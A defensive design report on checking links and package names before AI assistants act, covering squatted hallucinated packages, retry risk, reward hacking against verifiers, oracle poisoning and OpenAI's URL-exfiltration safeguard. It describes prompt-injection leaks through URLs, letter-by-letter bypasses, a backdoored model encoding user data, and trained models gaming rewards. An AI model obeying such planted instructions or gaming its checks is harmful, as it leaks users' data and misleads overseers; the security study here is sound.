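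Attackers who buy expired domains can put them to use quickly. Infoblox's *$7 Million in Expired Domains Fuel a Streaming Empire* (2026) follows a group that runs illegal sports streams and uses some of the same domains to control infected computers. The group had bought names that once belonged to charities, newspapers and well-known companies, including one that thousands of other websites still contact every day. Of the purchases that Infoblox could date, 24% were in use on the day of purchase and about three quarters within a week. A quarterly review of trusted domains would miss nearly all of them before they were in use.

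A checker that also reads the page may not do much better, since the attacker decides what each visitor receives. Infoblox's *Dropcatch Scavengers* (2026) describes an attacker who takes over domains from which hacked websites load a script. The attacker sends the malicious version to requests for the exact address that appears in a hacked site, and sends any other request a real, widely used graphics library under the same file name. Another attacker redirects people only if they arrive from a search engine, and leaves suspected scanners on the original page.

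### Pages on somebody else's domain

An attacker who uses shared hosting doesn't need their own domain. The fake Wells Fargo page used Google's domain, certificate and server, so it would have passed even a test of whether the domain belonged to a well-known company.

The same method works at large scale. Rashid reports more than 17,000 AI-written phishing pages aimed at cryptocurrency users on GitBook, a platform for software manuals, many of them made to look like product documentation. *Dropcatch Scavengers* mentions a gang posing as support technicians that opened nearly 10,000 accounts a month on Microsoft's Azure hosting service and abandoned each site after a short time. Blocking the platform's whole domain would stop the gang but would also block every legitimate customer's site.

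A GitHub address has the form owner/project, but users tend to remember only the project. If someone tells a coding assistant to fetch a project by its short name, the model has to supply the owner, and for recent projects it often guesses wrong. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker has opened an account under the wrong guess and published a project there with hidden instructions for the assistant. They ran each setup 20 times in coding tools such as Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot. The tools fetched the attacker's project in 35% to 100% of runs, depending on the product and model, and carried out the instructions in 20% to 65% of all runs. Checking that the project exists before fetching it would not have changed these results, because the attacker's project did exist.

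Account names can also lapse. If a platform releases the name of a deleted account, the next person to take it can publish a project or an AI model at the old address, and every script that refers to that address will fetch the new content. Checking the name won't reveal the change, because the name is still the same.

### What a name costs

None of these routes is expensive. PyPI and npm charge nothing for an upload, require little more than an email address and don't review a newcomer's first package. Finding the names costs more than registering them, but Churilov's whole run of 199,840 answers cost about $1,160 in model fees, and an attacker interested in one topic could spend a small fraction of that. A new domain requires a registration fee, which Unit 42 regards as a negligible obstacle, and an attacker can avoid that fee by opening an account on a free hosting platform.

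Lapsed domains with a good history cost more than others. The streaming group paid more than $430,000 for about 160 of them, or some $2,700 each, and Infoblox estimates that the group spent over $7 million in total. Infoblox accidentally let one of its own domains lapse, and the buyer wanted $40,000 to return it. Buyers pay for age, incoming links and reputation, but a liveness check tests for none of these, so an attacker who only needs to pass the check can use the cheapest name available.

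### How often attackers register invented names

Attackers have not taken most of the invented names, even at these low prices. By early November, other people had registered 25 (1.1%) of the 2,282 package names that Churilov's five models invented in April 2026.

An accident made it possible to test whether publicity speeds this up. The day after sending the list of shared names to PyPI and Socket in confidence, Churilov mistakenly put it in a public repository, where it stayed for six months. In that time, 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones were registered, nearly the same rate. The main comparison was limited to names of similar length and frequency that four of the five models had invented. Of these, 0 of 87 published names and 2 of 101 unpublished ones were registered.

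Publishing the list had no detectable effect, but the test could only have detected a big one. With groups of this size, it had a good chance of detecting a rise from 1% to about 10.5%, but little chance of detecting a rise to 3%. It's also unclear how many attackers knew of the list, whose archived copy had 20 downloads. An article naming the same packages on a popular site might have a different effect.

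The purpose of most of the 25 registrations is unclear. One package contained malware, which npm has since removed. One was an empty placeholder whose publisher said it was reserving the name, and another contained no code. Churilov didn't inspect the files in the remaining 22, some of which may belong to researchers or to programmers who liked the name. There is clearer evidence of older attacks, since the models still suggest at least 23 names that hosted malware before the registries took it down.

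The low rate is good evidence that existence checks are worth running, since today such a check would reject about 99 of every 100 names the models invented. If registered inventions come up about as often as unregistered ones, the two rates together imply that about 4 to 6 in every 10,000 packages a model names would be inventions that somebody has since registered. That may well be an acceptable risk for an assistant that drafts code for a programmer to read.

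The 1% figure describes names before the liveness check, so it is much less informative about names that pass. The check removes invented names that nobody has registered, so the risk from the rest depends on who owns them. Of Churilov's 25 names, at least one (4%) carried malware. The share would be 92% if all 22 uninspected packages were malicious, but it is probably much closer to 4%. The starting point looks worse for domains, where Interisle (2026), a consulting firm that studies the domain market, found that security companies had already blocklisted 10% of those registered in 2025 under generic endings such as `.com`. There is no published count of how many invented domains attackers go on to register.

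A base rate also measures what attackers have done so far, not what they could do. It was low in 2026 partly because other ways of spreading malware worked well enough. If more assistants install packages without asking, attackers will gain more from registering a name, and the rate should rise even if the models and the check stay the same. An attacker targeting one company's developers needs to register only one name that the developers' assistant invents, even if thousands of others remain unregistered.

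The average is therefore a poor guide for an assistant that installs software or handles passwords by itself, because one false acceptance can give an attacker control of a machine or an account. It's an even worse guide if the assistant retries after each failure, because every retry discards a name that nobody owns and gives the model another chance to generate one that somebody owns.

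## What retrying and training do to a weak check

To see how much retrying matters, suppose an assistant retries until an address passes the liveness check. Each address the model proposes is correct with probability p, dead with probability d, or live and hostile with probability h, where p + d + h = 1. For now, assume these probabilities are the same on every try, regardless of earlier results.

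The assistant returns a hostile address on the first try with probability h. To return one on the second try, it has to draw a dead address and then a hostile one, which has probability dh. For the third try the probability is d<sup>2</sup>h. Over at most N tries, these add up to

h(1 + d + d<sup>2</sup> + … + d<sup>N−1</sup>) = h(1 − d<sup>N</sup>)/(1 − d).

The same sum with p in place of h gives the probability of returning a correct address. When we divide the probability of returning a hostile address by the sum of the two probabilities, the factor containing N cancels, so the hostile share of the returned addresses is h/(p + h). The retry limit affects how often the assistant returns an address, but not what share of those addresses is hostile.

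For an easy question with p = 0.697, d = 0.30 and h = 0.003, the hostile share is 0.003/0.7, or about 0.43%. That is hardly worse than the 0.3% risk on a single draw. For a hard question with p = 0.05, d = 0.94 and h = 0.01, it is 0.01/0.06, or about 17%, against 1% on a single draw. The risk builds up as the limit rises:

| Tries allowed (hard question) | No address returned | Correct address | Hostile address |
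|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 73.4% | 22.2% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 53.9% | 38.4% | 7.7% |
| 50 | 4.5% | 79.6% | 15.9% |
| No limit | 0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |

In every row, one returned address in six is hostile, because the check removes only the dead ones.

An attacker can also change the probabilities by registering a dead name that the model produces. If that name makes up 10% of the model's draws, d falls to 0.84 and h rises to 0.11. The hostile share is then 0.11/0.16, or 69%.

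Some live pages are neither correct nor hostile. If u is the probability of a live but unrelated page, the hostile share becomes h/(p + u + h). Suppose that, in the hard question, 4 of the 94 percentage points assigned to dead addresses belong instead to unrelated pages that load. The hostile share falls from 17% to 10%, but only because the total now includes more useless pages. The user gets the right page half the time instead of five times in six.

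The check can still be worth running. If a correct address is worth 1, a hostile one −C, and no address 0, then a single draw is worth p − Ch on average, and retrying until something passes is worth (p − Ch)/(p + h). Retrying therefore multiplies the value of a single draw, by about 17 for the hard question, but never changes its sign. The break-even value of C is p/h, which is 5 for the hard question and about 232 for the easy one. An assistant that suggests background reading can accept those odds, but one about to enter a password on a hard question shouldn't. It could still run the check once and, if the address fails, report that it found nothing, which keeps the risk of a hostile address at 1%.

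### Each failure suggests a harder question

The formula treats p as known and fixed, but an assistant gets a mix of easy and hard questions and doesn't know which kind it has. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this situation in programming. They concluded more generally that if a verifier sometimes accepts wrong outputs, resampling can't raise accuracy past a ceiling, however much computing power is available.

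The researchers judged an imperfect verifier against a much better one. The imperfect verifier was the few tests per task that come with HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks. The better one was HumanEval+, which adds many more tests for the same tasks. They counted a program as a false acceptance if it passed the HumanEval tests but failed the HumanEval+ tests. They used at least 200 programs per task from each model.

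Among programs that passed the basic tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. For several weak models, even the passing programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempt, so unlimited retries couldn't close the gap.

Stroebl and colleagues then scored the results, giving 1 point for a correct program, 0 for no program, and a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for a false acceptance. They looked for the retry limit, up to 200, that earned the most points, without counting the computing used. With a 4-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. False acceptances rose much more slowly with retries for the Code Llama and Command families, so their best limits were far higher when the penalty was small. The researchers found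 no explanation for this difference between models.

A simple model in their appendix explains why the best limit is so low. It uses values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. The model solves easy tasks 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time, and 58% of tasks are easy. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Easy tasks rarely produce a rejection, so a rejection is strong evidence that the task is hard. Working through those values gives:

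| Rejections so far | Chance that the task is hard | Chance that a pass on the next attempt is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 16% |
| 1 | 83% | 42% |
| 2 | 97% | 58% |

By the third attempt, a passing program is more likely to be wrong than right, although the tests haven't changed. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) similarly proves that, for mathematics problems, the expected share of false acceptances rises with the number of attempts a model needs before an answer passes. An assistant should likewise be more suspicious of a live address that it found after six dead ones, and it can easily record the number of retries.

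### What later work adds

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives an exact formula that includes the retry result as a special case. If a verifier accepts correct outputs with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f, the chance of ending with a correct output after N samples is (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)<sup>N</sup>), where a = τp and s = a + f(1 − p). A liveness check that accepts every correct address has τ = 1, and f(1 − p) equals h, so the ceiling a/s becomes p/(p + h).

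More samples never hurt in Iyengar's formula, while the optimal limits above are small, because the scoring differs. Iyengar treats returning nothing and returning something wrong as equal failures, while Stroebl and colleagues penalize a wrong output more. The second scoring is more realistic for an assistant that installs software.

Another apparent conflict arises because "false positive rate" is used in two senses. Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models pass HumanEval's tests more often, from 1.5% of wrong programs for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that passing programs from stronger models are wrong less often. Both can be true because a strong model writes few wrong programs, but those few are nearly right. A designer who switches to a better model therefore has to measure the check's error rate again, since the old rate was measured on the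 old model's mistakes.

Running the same check repeatedly helps only if its errors vary from run to run. Iyengar tested this with eight language models as judges. On one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight, and taking a majority of nine calls instead of one made almost no difference. On a set of difficult science questions, the extra calls raised final accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Repeating a liveness check doesn't help, because its verdict on a hostile page doesn't vary.

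Researchers also differ on whether a small trial can predict the results of many retries. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that performance with many samples generally cannot be predicted from performance with few. Iyengar adds assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks and forecasts fairly well, with an average error of 1.9 points for runs of up to 8,192 samples. That test used a simulated verifier with fixed error rates, which is optimistic because an attacker can raise h after the trial.

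### When the check becomes a reward

Developers can also use a check's verdicts to train the model, commonly in one of two ways. They can treat the verdicts as labels and train the model to imitate only the outputs that pass. Or they can use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which the model gives several answers to the same question, a program scores each one 1 or 0, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

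If a liveness check provides the score and a group of eight links contains seven dead links and one that is live but hostile, training pushes the model towards the hostile link. Even without an attacker, a model could earn a perfect score by always returning the home page of any large website, which passes the check for every question.

The main conclusion of *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, is that the damage a faulty check does depends mostly on whether the model can learn to trigger its errors. In one experiment it covers, researchers reversed the rewards for a random 40% of questions, and the trained model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, the verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean verifier. A model can also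 learn to trigger a liveness check's errors, because the same live address passes every time.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared rule-based and model-based verifiers while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The rule-based verifier compared each final answer with a key. More than 99% of the answers it accepted were right, but on average it rejected 14% of correct answers, often because of their format. Having a small language model recheck the rejected answers raised the trained model's average benchmark score from 55.0% to 57.3%.

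Next they fine-tuned the small model to be a better verifier. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, its precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) rose from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it recognised rose from 49% to 62%. But it was worse as a source of rewards. The model in training found patterns that the verifier wrongly accepted, and from about step 450 the verifier's rewards diverged from those of GPT-4o, the reference. The best benchmark average in that run was 55.6%. In separate tests, empty characters and garbled text easily fooled verifiers that write out their reasoning. The experiment covers one subject and mostly one model, but it is a clear case of a verifier that improved on ordinary answers and still failed when a model was trained against it.

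A more accurate verifier can limit the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak and a strong language model as judges that award points for meeting listed criteria. With the strong judge, 15–21% of the newly awarded points in medicine were undeserved, with no upward trend. With the weak judge, according to Gupta and Joshi, the share grew from 39% to 65% during training.

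It is unclear whether training creates this behavior or only preserves what the original model already did. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites an experiment suggesting that the untrained model could already produce the wrong programs that the trained model produces. In the paper's own experiments, exploitation increased when the same shortcut worked across many questions, and this effect disappeared when each question got its own copy of the model. If this carries over to links, a liveness check is a particularly poor reward, because few shortcuts work on as many questions as linking to a home page that always loads.

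### Rewarding citations

Invented citations may be another example of this problem. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to open models at successive stages of training. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% before *post-training*, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and 56.7% after it. A scoring model that used only surface features, without checking whether sources existed, scored the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

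Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven". The study didn't vary the reward during training, and a model that has learned to follow instructions would also supply citations on request. One of the study's predictions also failed, since invention didn't rise most on the questions where the incentive to invent was strongest.

Adding a link checker to the reward would help by removing the reward for inventing sources. The easiest remaining way to score would be to cite real pages without using them, and there is evidence that search agents do something similar. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes "tool-call hacking" in agents rewarded for correct formatting and a correct final answer. These agents call search tools to meet the format requirement, but changing what the tools return doesn't change their reasoning or answers.

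Ma and colleagues' remedy begins with an existence check. The search tools give every piece of evidence an ID, and at each step the agent has to state whether the evidence helped and cite the relevant IDs. It gains a point if the format is right, the statement agrees with the citations, and the IDs exist, and loses a point otherwise. An agent could pass this check by citing any ID it had just received, so a second reward tests whether its statement depends on the cited evidence. The system degrades that evidence and measures whether the agent becomes less likely to call it helpful. A third reward compares the final answer with the evidence.

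*ATTRICITE* (2026) instead trains a model to recover a citation removed from a published paper. The model reads the passage, searches for candidates and earns a reward only for choosing the paper that the author cited, so a real but unrelated paper earns nothing. This method requires an answer key, which an assistant doesn't have when a user asks a new question.

There is less evidence for agents that act as well as search. Gupta and Joshi found no dedicated training studies, but *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, reports one case in which an agent learned during training to put strings resembling ever more complex code into its tool calls. These strings overwhelmed the language model judging the calls, which then accepted some it should have rejected. Adding a check on style stopped the exploit.

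### Poisoning the registry that supplies the labels

In all these cases the model finds the check's weakness by itself, but if the check consults a public registry, an outsider can create one.

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, use PyPI to train models not to invent package names. Their method, *adaptive unlearning*, fine-tunes a finished model to suppress one kind of output:

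1. The model answers 20 programming requests several times and lists the packages that its code needs.
2. A script looks up each name in a stored copy of PyPI's index.
3. Training makes the names in the index more likely and the missing ones less likely, and holds the rest of the text close to the original model's.
4. Once a request stops producing invented names, or has been in use for five rounds, the model rewords it and the cycle continues.

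The share of invented names fell from 21.2% to 2.6% for a DeepSeek coding model with 7 billion parameters, and from 27.8% to 6.1% for one with 16 billion. The smaller model's average coding score rose slightly, while the larger one's fell by about four points. The 40 new test prompts were rewordings of the same 20 requests, so it's unclear how well the effect extends to other tasks.

Unlike checking names at run time, the method also protects users whose tools run no check. It should also reduce retries. In the retry formula, it moves probability from d to p, which lowers the hostile share.

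The label records only that a name exists. In one example, the model stopped recommending the invented packages `wsgi` and `asgi` for a web framework and learned to recommend `uvicorn` and `wsgiref`. Python has included `wsgiref` in its standard library since 2006, so nobody needs to install it. The registry still lists a package under that name, so training reinforced the recommendation.

An attacker can exploit this gap, which Spracklen and colleagues call *oracle poisoning* (the oracle is the source of the labels). Before the developers copy the index, the attacker registers a package name that the model tends to invent. The lookup then labels the name valid instead of invented, and training strengthens the suggestion it should have removed. Nothing in the training loop signals an error. Unlike a false acceptance at run time, which affects one answer, this error becomes part of the model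 and reaches everyone who uses it, even if the registry later deletes the package.

Spracklen and colleagues describe this attack but didn't carry it out, so nobody knows how much effect a single planted name would have. The opportunity is also rare so far, because outsiders registered only about 1% of the invented names in Churilov's study within six months. But an attacker would naturally start with the names that models repeat most.

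If the attacker registers the name after the developers have copied the index, the label stays correct and the training protects users from the new package. An older copy is safer against planted names, but it also labels every legitimate package published since then as invented. Spracklen and colleagues recommend auditing the copy for planted names before training, but the auditor has to tell a planted package from a legitimate one, and the registry lookup returns the same answer for both.

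## Stating what must be true before the assistant acts

Before an assistant installs a package, it needs to know that the package comes from the project the user meant, not just that a package with that name exists. So for each action, the designer should first write down what must be true when the assistant takes it, then look for a check that tests exactly that.

"This link is safe" is too vague for a script to test. For a login at Northbank, a fictional bank, a designer could instead write, "The page's domain belongs to Northbank at the moment the assistant enters the password, even if someone has registered similar names, obtained certificates for them and copied the bank's pages."

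The last part describes the attacker. Without it, a designer might settle for a check that works only against accidents or a weaker attacker. PyPI's file hashes, for example, don't protect against a publisher who uploads malware. The time matters too, because a domain can change hands between a review and the action that relies on it.

### Six statements about an address

The table lists six statements that designers easily confuse, roughly from easiest to hardest to test. For each one, the last column gives an address that responds even though the statement is false.

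| Statement | Example where it is true | Address that answers although it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Something answers here | Northbank's page of interest rates loads | (None) |
| This exact address was public before the conversation | A search engine recorded a newspaper article last week | An address containing the user's email address, on a server that returns 200 for every path |
| This domain belongs to the named organisation | `northbank.example` belongs to Northbank | The copied login page at `northbank-business.example` |
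| The content is what a reviewer saw | A package file has the same hash as the one a colleague read | A newer release of that package, which nobody has read |
| The content supports the claim | The assistant writes that Northbank pays 3%, and the cited page gives 3% | A page on the bank's history, cited for the interest rate |
| This party may receive this secret | Northbank may receive the user's Northbank password | A real newspaper's site, which has no use for that password |

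These counterexamples show that "something answers here" doesn't imply any of the other five statements. A later statement doesn't imply the earlier ones either. For example, Northbank's domain still belongs to Northbank when its server is down, and a personal password-reset link can lead to the right bank even though its exact address was never public.

Whether a party may receive a secret depends on both the party and the secret. Northbank may receive the user's Northbank password but not their email password, so the assistant can't decide from a list of trustworthy sites alone.

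Even a 200 response doesn't establish that the requested page exists or that its main content was returned. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* reports that in October 2026, 13.1% of the sites that answered a request for a random, non-existent path returned a 200. About a fifth of the real pages that returned a 200 to a simple script didn't contain their main content, often because the script received only an empty frame that a browser would have filled in.

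Mistaking a 200 response for the cited page can also distort a later check of whether the source supports a claim. The same paper used a language model to judge whether cited sources that had supported a claim in 2023 still did so on the live page. When the analysis treated every 200 response as the cited page, 21.9% of the sources seemed to have stopped supporting the claim. When it excluded error pages, bot blocks and empty frames, the figure fell to 5.8%. A support checker should therefore confirm that it received the cited page before reporting that the source doesn't support the claim.

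### Which statements each action needs

The same address can be fine for one action and dangerous for another, so the conditions belong to the action.

| Action | What must be true | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Citing a page | The content supports the claim. If the sentence names an organisation as the source, the page is that organisation's. | A reader believes something false |
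| Reading a page automatically | The exact address was public before the conversation, or the site may receive whatever the address contains | A stranger's server receives private data |
| Installing a package | The name belongs to the project the user meant, and the files are the ones a reviewer saw | An attacker's code runs on the machine |
| Logging in | The domain belongs to the organisation, and the organisation may receive this password | An attacker takes over the account |
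| Paying | The domain belongs to the payee, the payee may receive the card details, and the payee and amount are the ones the user approved | The money goes to the wrong person |

For a payment, the user is the reviewer, and the content is the payee and the amount.

The table omits "something answers here" because the assistant usually finds that out by trying. For example, it can't enter a password if the page doesn't load. A liveness check saves a wasted attempt and, for citations, spares the reader a dead link, but passing one isn't enough to justify any of these actions.

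A permission such as "the assistant may use the browser" is too broad for this purpose because it covers reading, logging in and paying, which need different conditions.

### What the attacker can do

Designers don't need a long catalogue of attackers. Five abilities cover most of the cases in the table:

- **Buying a domain.** The attacker can publish pages there for search engines to record. If the name used to belong to the organisation, an old list will still show the organisation as its owner.
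- **Getting a certificate.** This threatens "this domain belongs to the named organisation" if the designer takes any valid certificate as proof of who the operator is.
- **Using shared hosting.** As with the fake Wells Fargo page, an ownership check on the domain passes, and so does a rule that allows secrets to go to that domain.
- **Breaking into a genuine site.** The domain still belongs to the organisation, so the ownership check is correct and doesn't help. The attacker can change what a reviewer saw, alter the passage that supported a claim, and read passwords that visitors enter.
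- **Showing bots a different page.** This threatens both statements about content, because the checker and the user read different text.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, describes a page that showed its hostile text only to requests labelled as coming from Anthropic's Claude. A person who opened the page would not have seen that text. But responding differently to different visitors isn't good evidence of an attack, because ordinary sites do it too. In the October 2026 measurements, 43.5% of the pages that had refused the simple script returned a 200 to an automated browser.

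An attacker can do all five things at short notice, but none of them lets the attacker put a new address into a record that somebody else made last week. OpenAI has built a check that relies on this.

### Private data in a web address

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) deals with one threat, the leaking of private data through web addresses. A program that requests a page sends the server the full address, and servers commonly log these addresses. An attacker who can get an assistant to put private data into an address can then read the data in the log.

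The usual way to do this is *prompt injection*, in which the attacker plants instructions in a web page or an email and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Suppose the user has mentioned a medical appointment. The planted text asks the model to load an image from `https://collector.example/image?note=` with the appointment added to the end of the URL. The request sends the appointment to the attacker's server, which returns a harmless picture.

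A liveness check makes this attack succeed. The script has to request the address to find out whether it answers, and the request delivers the data. A HEAD request is no better than a GET request, because both contain the address. If the data is in the subdomain, even the name lookup can carry it to the attacker's server.

*Silent Egress* (2026) tested assistants that preview links automatically, using only local machines. The attack caused an unintended request with a probability of about 0.89, while the assistant's reply looked normal, so the user may notice nothing. Checks that examined only the reply missed 95% of the successful attacks. PromptArmor, a security company, points out that Telegram and Slack also fetch links in messages to build previews, so a link in the assistant's reply can leak data before anybody clicks on it.

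Searching each address for private text isn't a reliable defence, because the model can encode the text first. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), a model with a hidden backdoor encodes the user's details and sends them in what looks like an ordinary search query.

Telling the model to keep a secret doesn't help much either. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested attacks that presented the leak as part of the assigned task. These attacks succeeded 31.9% of the time when the model had a confidentiality instruction and 38.1% when it had none, a difference that could be chance. The model could resist if the instruction listed the specific ways the secret might leak, which is another reason to write conditions for each action.

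### From trusted sites to known addresses

Letting the assistant open only well-known sites is not a sufficient defence, according to OpenAI, for two reasons. Many legitimate sites have links that redirect elsewhere, so a link that starts on a trusted domain can lead to the attacker's. A strict list also produces so many false alarms that people learn to click through the warnings.

The redirect problem had already affected ChatGPT. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) describes an earlier check that always accepted addresses on `bing.com`. Microsoft's search engine wraps its results in `bing.com` links that redirect to the listed site. Tenable's researchers had their own pages listed on Bing, then used the wrapped links to make ChatGPT load images from sites the check was supposed to block. The links were on Microsoft's domain, but the designer needed a statement about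 where they led.

OpenAI's newer check ignores reputation and tests whether the exact address was already public. It works in three steps:

1. A crawler visits public web pages and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When the assistant is about to fetch an address automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the crawler's index.
3. If the address is there, the assistant loads it. Otherwise, the system either tells the assistant to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation and lets the user decide.

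The lookup works mainly because the crawler builds its index independently of what the user told the assistant. A URL containing the user's appointment won't be in that index, except by coincidence, so the lookup will fail even if the attacker owns the server, holds a valid certificate and returns a 200 for every path.

A missing address is best understood as an unknown verdict, because the page may be harmless and simply new. Asking the user replaces the condition "this exact address was public" with "this party may receive this secret", which the user can better judge. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a version in which the system either shows the user the information the assistant would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request.

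OpenAI acknowledges that the check's guarantee is narrow. The check is meant to stop an assistant from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself". It doesn't guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy, that the page contains no harmful instructions, or that the site won't try to manipulate the user. Once a crawler has recorded a fake bank page, the page's address passes. The check is right to let the assistant read that page, but a pass is useless for deciding whether to log in.

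### What it would take to defeat the check

The assistant can reveal the secret through its choice of addresses in the index, even though none of those addresses can contain it. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security blogger's summary of OpenAI's technical paper, explains the method, which the paper also acknowledges. The attacker needs 36 public pages, one for each letter and digit. If the planted instructions get the assistant to open them in the right order, the attacker can read the secret from the order of requests in the server's log.

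If the index has M pages, the attacker learns at most log<sub>2</sub> M bits from each visit by seeing which page the assistant chose. With 36 pages, that is about 5.2 bits. Leaking a six-digit code takes six visits with ten pages, or two with a thousand, since 1,000<sup>2</sup> is a million. The attacker can therefore leak data in fewer visits by getting more pages into the index.

The pages are easy to make. It is harder to get the crawler to record them, get the instructions in front of the model, and have the model follow them without a mistake over many requests. In *Silent Egress*, splitting the data across several requests reduced the attack's score on one measure of leakage by 73%. Without the index, one request can carry a whole paragraph. The check therefore limits how much each request can leak, which protects a long document much better than a short code.

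Embrace The Red suggests keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes, or refusing to open the same address twice in a session. Either would disrupt an attacker who has only one page per letter, but not one who has enough pages to avoid repeats. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that an attack of the second kind, against an earlier safeguard, used a numbered set of ready-made addresses for each character. Limiting the total number of automatic visits would restrict the leak more directly, but it would also hamper long research tasks.

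The rule also has to exclude addresses that the attacker supplies during the conversation. Claude's fetching tool could open only addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, plus links on pages it had already fetched. According to Willison, the researcher Ayush Paul used the link permission to lead Claude through a site letter by letter, and obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed that permission. As Embrace The Red understands it, ChatGPT also accepts addresses that the user typed. This is less of a problem because the attacker would have to write the address before the assistant could add any secrets to it.

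Some evidence suggests that ChatGPT resists these attacks in practice. *The Framing Gap* found no leaks in 48 valid trials on ChatGPT, although the same attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time on the model without the product around it. The experiment couldn't show which part of the product made the difference. With only 48 trials, a true success rate as high as 6% could have produced no leaks.

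Another objection is that public addresses sometimes contain secrets. *The Silent Spill* (Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues, 2026) searched 6.1 million addresses from web archives, paste sites and services that scan links for malware. It found 12,331 potential exposures, including 26 live password-reset links. The researchers checked samples by hand, and in most categories 10–15% were false alarms. These findings make it less safe to assume that a public address contains nothing private, but they barely weaken OpenAI's guarantee, because anybody could already read those addresses. The remaining danger is that opening a one-time link may have a side effect, such as using up the link.

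### What the check costs users

Many good addresses won't be in a public index. Shared documents, parcel-tracking pages and internal company sites are private by design, and a news story may be too recent for the crawler to have found. Exact matching also fails when a link has an extra tracking parameter, because that makes it a different address. In all these cases the user gets a warning or the assistant looks for another source. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how often users get these warnings. The rate matters because frequent warnings would bring back the click-through habit that OpenAI disliked in trusted-site lists.

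Users with more to lose can choose a stricter rule. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that web browsing in the optional Lockdown Mode uses only stored copies of pages, so no live requests leave the company's network. The letter-by-letter method then fails for browsing because the attacker's server receives no visits to log. But the mode also turns off deep research, agent mode and file downloads, and OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page warns that search results may be stale or missing.

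Even with this setting, data can still leak, because a check protects only the routes that pass through it. Embrace The Red reports that ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps once lacked the link check. *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, November 2026) reported that the security company Check Point had bypassed Lockdown Mode through the feature that previews web pages inside a chat. OpenAI had fixed the flaw on September 18.

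## Choosing signals: what phishing detection shows about the cost of faking them

Once a designer has written down what must be true, such as "this domain belongs to Northbank", the check needs evidence for it. A *signal* is an observable fact used as evidence, such as a domain's age or a brand name in an address. Signals differ most in their *cost of faking*, which is the money, time, skill or access an attacker needs to make the signal appear. A signal that is easy to fake can still catch careless attackers, but it fails against an *adaptive attacker*, who knows which checks a designer uses and changes the attack to pass them.

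Phishing is a good place to study these costs because attackers and defenders have been adapting to each other for more than twenty years. *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of phishing domains, distinguishes three routes for attackers, who can register a domain, break into somebody else's website or open a hosting account. The cost of faking a signal also depends on which route the attacker takes.

### Blocklists

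A blocklist records addresses already identified as malicious. Checking an address against it is a simple lookup, which the main browsers do by default. A match is strong evidence of an attack, but a miss is little evidence that a page is safe, because somebody has to notice a malicious page before they can list it.

Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, measured how many victims arrive before that happens. Many phishing pages load images or scripts from the real company's website, so the company's own logs record visits to the fake page. The researchers collected a year of these records at a large financial company, ending in September 2019. The records covered about 39% of the server names that the researchers knew phishers had used against the company. They then compared the visits with the time at which each page first appeared in a list of phishing addresses. The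 average attack went like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 h 42 min before detection | First visit, probably the attacker testing the page |
| 8 h 44 min before | The first victim arrives |
| Detection | 63% of the victims have already visited |
| 1 hour after | Browser warnings cut the attack's success to 72% of its earlier level |
| 2 hours after | Success is down to 44% |
| 7 hours after | Success settles below 10% |
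| 12 h 26 min after | The last victim arrives |

Browser warnings work well once they appear, but by then most of the damage has happened. The average detection time probably understates the problem, because it excludes pages that were never listed.

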